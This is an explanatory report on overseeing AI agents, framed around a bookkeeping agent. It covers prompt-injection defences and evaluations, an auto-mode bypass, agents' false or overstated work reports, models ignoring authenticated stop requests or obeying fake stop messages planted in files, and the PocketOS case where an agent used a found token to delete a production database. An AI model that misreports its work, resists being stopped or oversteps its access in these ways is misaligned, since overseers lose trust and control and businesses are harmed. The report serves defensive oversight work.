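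Suppose the fraudulent email with the 23rd invoice gives a new account number. The second model extracts the number, and the software labels it as coming from an email. If the firm's policy allows account numbers only from its supplier file, the software blocks the payment, however convincing the email is.

FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives data two labels. Integrity (I) records how far the system can trust the data, and confidentiality (C) records how restricted it is. If the agent combines items a and b, the result takes the lower integrity and the higher confidentiality:

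$$I_{ab} = \min(I_a, I_b), \qquad C_{ab} = \max(C_a, C_b)$$

An email that combines a supplier's message with a payroll letter is therefore as untrustworthy as the message and as confidential as the letter, so the harness can refuse to send it outside the firm. But an agent that reads a lot of material soon has a context too untrusted or too confidential to act on. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted content in variables that the main model can pass along without reading.

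These designs do not stop an attacker from putting a false amount in an email, because the attacker can lie in the data without giving any instructions. Somebody also has to write the labels and policies. The designs also make the agent somewhat less useful. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for prompt injection, while an unprotected agent solved 84%. That loss seems acceptable for a payments agent, since a person can finish the tasks it fails.

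### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared how well Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resist prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the work. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, using attacks that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

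No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, 5.83% succeeded, or 42 out of 720. Trajectory Labs also tested the products without these safeguards:

| | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The results are stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode, although Anthropic presents them as evidence for auto mode. If the 0.09% success rate covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test can't show how well it would protect a model that is easier to trick. Codex's Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%, which is better evidence that a reviewer can help, even though Codex did worse overall.

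The comparison between companies has limits too. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested, as a determined attacker would. The 10 runs of each scenario are not independent, so a few scenarios could account for most of the 42 successes. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and the OpenAI models did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have since released newer models. Attacks may also succeed in practice even where none did in the test.

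In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in Claude Code with Opus 5. It worked 80% of the time by getting the agent to run harmful code from a download. In a few runs, Claude noticed and tried to shut the malicious program down, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The attack was not a retest of the July scenarios. Willison, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), accepts a reader's point that it also wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions hidden in the content. The attack shows that an agent can score well on prompt injection and still be vulnerable to other attacks. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys inside it.

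### What data-protection law asks for

Two principles in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation are relevant to these settings. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires it to process only the personal data those purposes need. The principles apply to the firm even though software chooses which files to open. They cover payroll letters and the details of sole traders, but not a trade secret that identifies nobody.

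Agents make both principles harder to follow because they decide what data they need as they work. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton that gets funding from more than 85 companies, describes three risks in *Agentic AI* (2025). An agent may pull full customer records when it needs only a few fields, or keep large amounts of data in memory after finishing a task. It may also infer something sensitive, such as a health condition, from ordinary purchases.

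CIPL nevertheless wants the law to let organisations define purposes broadly enough for an agent's functions to evolve. Minimisation limits data to what the purpose requires, so a broader purpose weakens both principles. An agent whose purpose is "paying approved supplier invoices" has no reason to open a payroll letter, but one whose purpose is "supporting the firm's finances" might. CIPL also cites a Cologne court that assessed necessity for a whole dataset instead of item by item. That case concerned training an AI model, where nobody can say in advance which items will matter, whereas a firm that gives an agent one job can usually say which folder the agent needs.

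CIPL's technical suggestion is more useful. It would divide data stores by purpose or sensitivity and grant access only when the task matches, so an agent that schedules meetings could not open health records on the same phone. This also protects people who never chose to use the agent. Privacy International, a campaign group, asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer. The same question applies to staff and suppliers whose data is in a firm's mailbox.

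### A data specification for the bookkeeping agent

The owner could turn all this into a short specification, with a test for each rule:

| Question | Rule | How to enforce it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may it read? | Supplier invoices, purchase records and the supplier file | A separate invoice mailbox and an accounting login limited to purchases | Put a fake payroll letter in the main mailbox and ask the agent to find it |
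| What may it remember? | Nothing outside the accounting system | Memory off; saved sign-ins and files cleared after each run | Mention an invented supplier code, then ask for it in a new task |
| What may the provider keep? | No training; deletion within 30 days, apart from listed exceptions | A business plan and a written contract | Check the settings, export the data after deletion, and review the terms every quarter |
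| Where may it send data? | Payment drafts to the bank; emails to addresses in the supplier file | A list of permitted destinations, with everything else denied | Ask it to send a canary to an unlisted address by email, web form and link |
| Which data may set a payment? | Account numbers from the supplier file only | The harness compares every payment with the file, which the agent cannot edit | Add an invoice with altered bank details |

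The last row goes beyond the four questions because an agent allowed to read an email should not also be allowed to use its contents to direct a payment. The manager can still update the supplier file after confirming a change.

The agent should reach the bank through a restricted connection, if the bank offers one, and not through a browser. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records among the uses for its cloud browser, while Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts. Anthropic's advice is safer because a click is harder for software to check than a payment call.

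Even with a list of permitted addresses, the agent could send one supplier's prices to a competitor, because every supplier is on the list. The harness should attach only documents that belong to the recipient, and a person should read any email in which the agent writes its own text about an invoice. The owner can test these safeguards by setting up two fictitious suppliers and asking the agent, while it is writing to one, what the other charges.

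## Inspecting the agent's results and the record of its work

Permissions and approvals limit what the bookkeeping agent can do, but someone still has to check whether it did the job. When it finishes, it sends the office manager a short message saying that all 40 invoices have been paid and recorded. The manager can check the result (whether the right suppliers got the right amounts), the process (whether the agent paid them in an acceptable way) and the report (whether the message matches what happened).

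An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. It might pay every supplier correctly after opening payroll letters it had no reason to read. It might pay 39 invoices, give up on the last because the bank's system timed out, and still report that it paid all 40. Or it might pay a fraudster and describe the payment accurately.

### Correct results from a bad process

Most benchmarks check only the result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service and also checked whether each agent followed company rules and told customers the truth. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained a violation. GPT-5 did most of the judging, including of its own runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

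The seriousness of a violation depends on the rule. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score broke at least one procedural rule, but a frequent violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which may harm nobody. A process check is more useful if it covers a few rules that matter. For example, a program could check the record of the bookkeeping agent's work against the owner's data rules. Judging whether a process was sensible overall is harder. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), the automated verifier's judgments matched people's less often on process than on outcomes in all three settings tested.

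### What a trace holds and a summary leaves out

Besides the agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning, a trace may contain the plan, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The harness records some of this and the model writes the rest. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) therefore treats the plan, the log of tool calls and the final report as separate records. Only the log is independent of the agent's own account, so a reviewer should use it to check the other two.

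They compared these records in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. This figure understates how much of the work the reports covered, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims could therefore cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, and a true statement that the agent had paid 40 invoices would count as covering one payment.

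The other main result is more worrying. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. A manager who approved the plan and later reads a report that matches it could easily conclude that the agent followed it.

Reports also contain false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found that 37% had at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's records. It separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and found that 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved.

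There was often real work behind these claims. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version. The bookkeeping agent could make the same mistake by citing a genuine bank confirmation of last month's payment to the same supplier. A reviewer has to check that the evidence exists and that it is for the current payment.

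*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. The researchers gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit, and counted a file as touched if at least one distinctive line from it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the untouched files.

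The unread files contained problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted they had not read every file missed 77%, but their users knew to look further. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates will not hold for all work. A simple remedy is for the harness to count the opened files itself and print a line such as "opened 31 of 40 invoices" above the agent's report.

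### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence

The reasoning in a trace may not explain the agent's actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which models mentioned a hint they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. It also describes a warning sign in which a risk appears in a model's reasoning but the model makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The reasoning shown to the user may also be incomplete. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning, and it was typically 40 characters long, which suggests that the products had condensed it.

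Reasoning can still influence what an agent does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers gave small models a log showing whether a file was locked, then swapped in reasoning written for the opposite case. In one set of tests, an agent moved the locked file four times with its own reasoning and 39 times with the swapped reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated, and that the usual failure was a stated decision that did not follow from the agent's reasoning. This mismatch is difficult to measure, because its apparent rate varied tenfold with the method used to extract the decision from the text.

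A reviewer can therefore use the agent's reasoning to decide what to check. If the bookkeeping agent writes that it compared an account number with the supplier file, the reviewer can check the log to see whether it opened the file. Opening the file does not prove that the agent made the comparison, so the reviewer still needs to compare the numbers.

### Three studies of people reading traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on how well people find errors in the traces of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that plans with its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

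In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online cart, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could edit plans, take over the browser and inspect everything the agent did. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the cart contained only two.

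Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways to condense them. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation view gave a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots. A specification view listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, eight of whom had taken part before, then judged whether finished answers were correct.

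| Display | Wrong answers identified | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own three tasks, so easier tasks could explain some of the difference. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps and hides errors within them.

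For the last study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification view with the full trace, and recruited 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the original display and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
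| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers identified, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when identifying one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but not more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer rejections of correct answers. People who accepted a wrong answer became more confident in it. With only 12 participants, all these effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for misplaced confidence barely excludes no effect.

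The interface's design may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote its checklist by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. The interface made the agent's account easier to read but added no independent evidence. A product that generates such ticks automatically should base them on something other than the agent's account, such as the contents of the shopping cart.

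### When flawed work passes the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. The users described continuing to talk with an agent while paying attention only to whether the result seemed to work. Some knew they were cutting corners, while others realised it only after something went wrong.

The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a defect that made it fail the supplied checks. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

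Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They did something beyond running the supplied checks in 65 cases, so failing to check at all was rarely the problem. In 40 cases they examined a risk related to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of these and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed the remaining two of the 28 by less targeted means.

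In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A reasonable check, such as testing a cancelled charge, would miss this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The reviewer has to think of the right test, and asking the agent to "check the code" leaves that to the agent.

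Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. An employer choosing someone to review accounts prepared by an agent should therefore probably value bookkeeping skill over experience with agents.

A visible failure may also make people briefly more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. This result is tentative because the 11 cases came from only six participants.

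### Confidence as a measure of control

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases with a confidence rating, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed nearly twice the share of defects in the second round, but their average confidence barely changed.

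Dissanayake and colleagues looked for better signals with smart glasses that tracked gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. People who fixed a defect had made fewer and smaller eye movements on average. But when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures, those differences disappeared or reversed. The heart and breathing measures did not separate successes from failures at all.

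The time participants spent was more informative. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not, and they spent a larger share of that time without typing. Some of the difference arises because fixing a defect takes time once it is found. Requiring a minimum review time could simply make people wait longer. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but mainly when compared with each person's usual ratings, which a firm would first have to collect.

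Users' reports of feeling in control are thus poor evidence that they are in control. A survey could even favour the worse of two products if that product raises confidence without helping people find errors. Seeded faults are a better test, as they are for plans and approvals. Reviewers' confidence is also worth recording, because a reviewer who is wrong but unsure may ask for help instead of releasing the payment, as a certain one will.

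### Checking without reading everything

Automated tests check a result without anyone reading the trace, but they miss errors they don't cover. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), coding agents sometimes ran the file that contained the evaluators' hidden tests. When they did and a test passed, 28% of their code changes still failed the hidden tests. Jarmak describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an outside check.

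Who wrote the tests also matters. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that coding agents write tests and use the results to adjust their code, so a pass is no longer an independent assessment. Jarmak adds that a check may not have run properly on the right version of the work, or may be unable to tell good work from bad. For example, a test that every payment has an invoice number would still pass if an invoice were paid twice.

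Independent recomputation means working out the answer again by a separate route. A program could take the firm's purchase records and supplier file, calculate who should have received what, and compare that with the bank statement. Reading the actual state of a system tends to work better than judging it from a trace. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a coded check of the system's state agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model that reviewed the agent's run agreed on 95. Recomputation fails when both routes rely on the same bad input. If somebody enters a fraudster's account number in the supplier file, the program will confirm the payment. Recomputation also can't settle questions that have no computable answer, such as whether an email to a supplier was tactful.

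A second model can read far more than a person, but how well it finds errors depends on its instructions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compared each claim with the agent's records, guided by the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A reviewer that catches errors can still be hard to use. The one in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) identified 17 of 20 claims that had led to defects, but for each of these it also flagged about 26 faulty claims that had not.

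Two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among more accurate models and those from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found overlap even between two different kinds of automated judge. Model reviewers also tend to accept agents' claims. *OSReward* (2026) found that they accepted failed runs in which the agent declared success far more often than they rejected successful ones. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to decide whether the log supported a claim, the model accepted 67% of the claims in a sample, while a person accepted 36%. A firm that uses a second model should choose one from another developer, give it the bank statement as well as the agent's report, and test it on known errors.

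### Sampling 40 payments

The manager could also check a few payments thoroughly. Suppose two of the 40 are wrong and the manager picks 10 at random. Both wrong payments escape if they are among the 30 that nobody checks. The chance is 30/40 for one of them, and then 29/39 for the other:

$$\frac{30 \times 29}{40 \times 39} = \frac{870}{1560} \approx 0.56$$

The manager is therefore more likely than not to see 10 correct payments and conclude that all is well. Checking 20 lowers the chance of missing both wrong payments to 24%, but getting it below 5% takes 31 checks, which saves little work. These figures also assume that the manager recognises every wrong payment in the sample. A manager who spots each one only half the time has about a 76% chance of missing both when checking 10.

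Sampling is better for revealing an unreliable agent over time than for protecting any particular payment. If the agent makes two errors in every weekly batch, a manager who checks 10 payments a week and recognises any error has about a 90% chance of finding at least one within four weeks. But the agent will have made eight wrong payments in that time.

Comparing totals works differently because it covers every payment at once. If the agent pays £900 on a £90 invoice, the bank total will exceed the ledger total by £810. The manager will know that something is wrong, though not which payment to correct. But if the agent also writes the ledger, it may record £900 there too, and the totals will agree. The manager should instead use a total that someone fixed before the run, such as the sum of the approved invoices. Even then, each method misses some errors:

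| Error | Random sample of 10 | Bank total against the approved total | Program that matches every payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £900 paid on a £90 invoice | 25% chance of including it | Finds a difference of £810 | Finds it from the amount |
| Right amount sent to a fraudster's account | 25% chance of including it | Misses it | Finds it if the supplier file is correct |
| Same invoice approved and paid twice | Finds it only if the manager looks for the other copy | Misses it | Finds it if both copies have the same number |
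| One supplier overpaid by £50, another underpaid by £50 | 44% chance of including at least one | Misses both | Finds both from the amounts |
| Payment for goods that never arrived | 25% chance of including it | Misses it | Misses it without delivery records |

The program in the last column is the best use of effort for the 40 routine payments, and comparing totals is an easy way to check that it covered all of them. The manager can then spend the available time on unusual payments and a small random sample. The sample can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to program a check for, provided the manager checks the original order and delivery note and does not just reread the agent's explanation.

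## Watching, stopping and reversing an agent

By the time the office manager checks a finished batch of payments, the money has left the account. Someone who notices a problem during the run can still save the payments the agent has not yet made. The number of actions that go through first is

$$N = r \times (t_{notice} + t_{stop})$$

where r is the agent's actions per minute, t_notice is how long the problem goes unnoticed, and t_stop is how long it then takes to halt the agent. Suppose the agent pays 6 invoices a minute, and the manager takes 4 minutes to notice that it is using the wrong bank account and 30 seconds to stop it. The agent has then paid 6 × 4.5 = 27 of the 40 invoices.

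A stop button that worked instantly would have prevented only three of those payments. Noticing the problem after one minute would have prevented 18. Slowing the agent to one payment a minute would have limited the total to four or five, though the full run would then take 40 minutes instead of seven.

### What a watching user catches

Some products let the user follow the agent's screen as it works, a feature often called watch mode. OpenAI had the agent in its Atlas browser pause on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching.

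In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much watching an agent helps when a website is designed to manipulate its visitors. They built 16 sites, each with one dark pattern (a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make), such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, doing the other eight. Participants could pause a recording, and they signalled approval by letting it continue or disagreement by skipping the task.

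On 10 of the patterns, people avoided manipulation more often when they were watching the agent. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. The table shows some of the larger differences and both patterns where watching gave worse results.

| Manipulation | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while watching |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked consent box | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
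| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Misleading claims about what others chose | 100% | 91% |

Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so the last row differs by one person.

The improvement may owe more to Operator than to the people watching it. In an earlier test without a human watcher, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Watchers avoided each of those 11 at least 91% of the time. They did worse on the five that Operator had asked about, avoiding each between 25% and 82% of the time. Those five were the pre-ticked box, the confusing question, the disclosure, the disguised information and the registration.

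Participants mostly stepped in when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They also tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said of a shopping task, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Since participants watched recordings, the study does not measure how fast people react or how well they take over a live task.

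This suggests that a manager watching the bookkeeping agent's screen might notice the agent opening the wrong website but miss a wrong account number on the right one. The harness's check against the supplier file would catch the wrong number more reliably.

### Sending a correction

A manager who spots a mistake may want to correct the agent without ending the run. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 165 web tasks with a benchmark called InterruptBench. About 60% of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

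When the user added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 50% of tasks within 10 further actions and 55% within 30. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, reached 23%. Without the new message, Opus would have met the final request in only 13% of tasks, so it clearly used the correction. But Zou and colleagues did not compare these results with runs where the model had the whole request from the start, so some failures may have happened because the tasks were hard. The models are also about a year old.

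Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison on other tasks in *When Users Change Their Minds*. Across eight models, fully correct solutions were less common when the user reached the final request through several changes than when the user gave it in one message. Keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the average score on one test set from 0.367 to 0.467.

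Zou and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to compare walking and driving times to a university. When the user changed the starting point, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's form, and reported times for the wrong journey. The same failure could easily happen in accounts work, where a bookkeeping agent might reply "I'll use the other account" while the payment form still shows the first one. After a correction, an evaluator should therefore check the form or the payment itself and ignore the agent's acknowledgement.

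### What each kind of stop leaves behind

Stronger interventions than a correction can still leave work running or half done.

| Control | What it changes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no new steps | Open sign-ins, half-filled forms, information that goes out of date |
| Takeover | A person operates the browser or program | An agent that does not know what the person changed |
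| Stop one run | That run ends | Subagents, queued requests, a call already on its way |
| Stop all runs | Every run the control can reach ends | Scheduled jobs, payments already queued at the bank |
| Revoke credentials | New requests using them fail | Other credentials, sessions that stay open, unfinished work |

Whether a user can take over also depends on the interface working at that moment. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes tests in which the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the reviewer couldn't because the screen was frozen.

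Even a stop command can have surprising effects. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, a programming agent, Ctrl+C cancels the current operation at once, but only if no requests are waiting. Otherwise, GitHub explains, each press removes one waiting request while the current operation continues. If the agent is in the middle of writing a file, it finishes that file and abandons the rest of its planned changes.

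Agents that work in the background need separate attention. Anthropic says Claude Code has a separate key command for stopping all of a session's background subagents, which the user must press twice within three seconds. Background sessions also keep running after the user closes the screen that lists them. In ChatGPT, cloud browser tasks can continue after the user leaves the conversation, and users pause or delete scheduled tasks on a separate page. Some scheduled tasks start whenever a new email arrives, so stopping one run may not prevent another.

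Suppose the bookkeeping agent has divided the invoices among three subagents, each paying two a minute. If the manager's stop reaches only one of them after the 27th payment, the other two will pay the remaining 13 invoices in just over three minutes.

A stop can also interrupt an agent between two linked steps. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet recorded the payment, the accounts still show the invoice as unpaid, and the next run may pay it again. The usual safeguard is a unique reference for each payment, so that the payment system can reject a repeat. Whoever restarts the agent should also check the accounts against the bank's records first.

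### Asking the agent to stop

Some stop controls only send the model a message asking it to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to such messages. The researchers took records of agents at work, inserted a stop request at one of 10 points and observed what the model did next. The requests came in six versions, from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

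Over 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in records of real developers' sessions. Some carried on even after confirming the signature, often to finish the work. On the programming and command-line tasks, most of the models that failed to comply issued the next command instead of refusing, so a firm that searched its logs for refusals would miss them.

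The models complied much less often in a smaller set of runs without the signature system. On the command-line tasks, non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5. The signature may not account for the whole difference, because the system's instructions also told the models that stopping was an option.

An agent that obeys every stop message can be halted by a fake one. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and query results, again without signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A supplier could halt a firm's payments by putting such a message in an invoice, so a test of stopping should include fake requests as well as real ones.

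A harness avoids both problems if it stops the loop itself, on a signal that only authorised people can send. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared the two approaches using six mostly older or smaller models. When a stop message appeared in a tool's output, the models complied in 28 of 120 trials, and one model accounted for 20 of those. When the harness checked for the same message and ended the loop, all 120 trials stopped. The harness was designed to guarantee this, as Munirathinam acknowledges, but the result confirms that the mechanism worked with six different models. This harness would not protect against a forged message, because it reacted to text in a tool's output.

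Ending the loop does not stop programs that the agent has started elsewhere. For those, *The Law of Stop* (2026) points to ordinary measures that work whatever the model produces, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. The owner of the bookkeeping firm should know how to block the agent's bank login without using the agent's interface, and should practise doing so.

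### Stopping is not undoing

Once an agent has stopped, someone has to deal with what it has already done. Version control, which keeps a history of files, makes this easy for code and documents because any earlier version is available. Programming agents also have a simpler rewind function that reverses only some changes. In Claude Code, rewinding restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands or most edits by subagents. Anthropic warns that it does not replace version control. GitHub's equivalent skips files over 10 MB. GitHub states in one place that rewinding preserves the user's own later edits and in another that it reverts them, so it is safer to try it on a copy first.

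Staging an agent's changes avoids the need to undo them. The system collects the proposed changes, shows the user what they would alter and applies nothing until the user agrees. Payment drafts that wait at the bank for release work this way, provided the agent cannot pay by another route.

Restoring a backup replaces the current data with an earlier copy, so any changes made since then are lost. If the owner restores the accounts from Sunday's backup after a bad run on Monday, the accounts will no longer show Monday's payments, but the bank will still have made them. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, and someone has to have tested restoring from it.

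When there is no earlier state to restore, the firm can use a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one. If the agent pays £900 on a £90 invoice, the supplier can refund £810 or credit it against later invoices. Both the payment and the correction stay in the records. This remedy depends on the supplier's cooperation, and a fraudster won't cooperate. Some leaks can't be offset either. A firm can replace a leaked password, but it can't remove a price list from a competitor's knowledge. If an action can't be offset, the firm has to intervene before it takes effect.

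### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted its live database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

1. The agent, running in the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It came across login details that did not match.
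2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software send commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
4. It sent a single delete request. Railway's system carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation.
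5. The volume held the production database, and the backups vanished with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching at the time but only realised something was wrong when he began getting texts about failing systems. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The volume had the same name in staging and production, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. The agent's written instructions prohibited running destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

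The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Restoring the old backup left newer customers without accounts in PocketOS's database, though the payment company was still billing them.

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data and offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. He added that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious. Railway recovered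 the data, and both sides had confirmed this by 30 April, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. So an outside copy had survived, but for more than 30 hours the customer could not know this or use it.

### What would have helped PocketOS

| Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No production credentials where the agent could read them | Prevented the deletion |
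| Confirmation by a person, through a channel the agent could not use | Prevented it, if the person read the request |
| A gate on the agent's web requests | Prevented it, if the gate recognised the request as a deletion |
| A delay before deletion became final | Shortened the outage |
| A recent, separate backup that Crane could restore himself | Shortened the outage and limited the loss |
| Plan review | None, since the deletion was not part of the task |
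| Watching, or a stop button | None, since one request did all the damage |

It is less certain that a narrower token would have helped. The tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which projects or environments a program can reach, and he does not mention any that allow changes to domains but forbid deletions. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production database.

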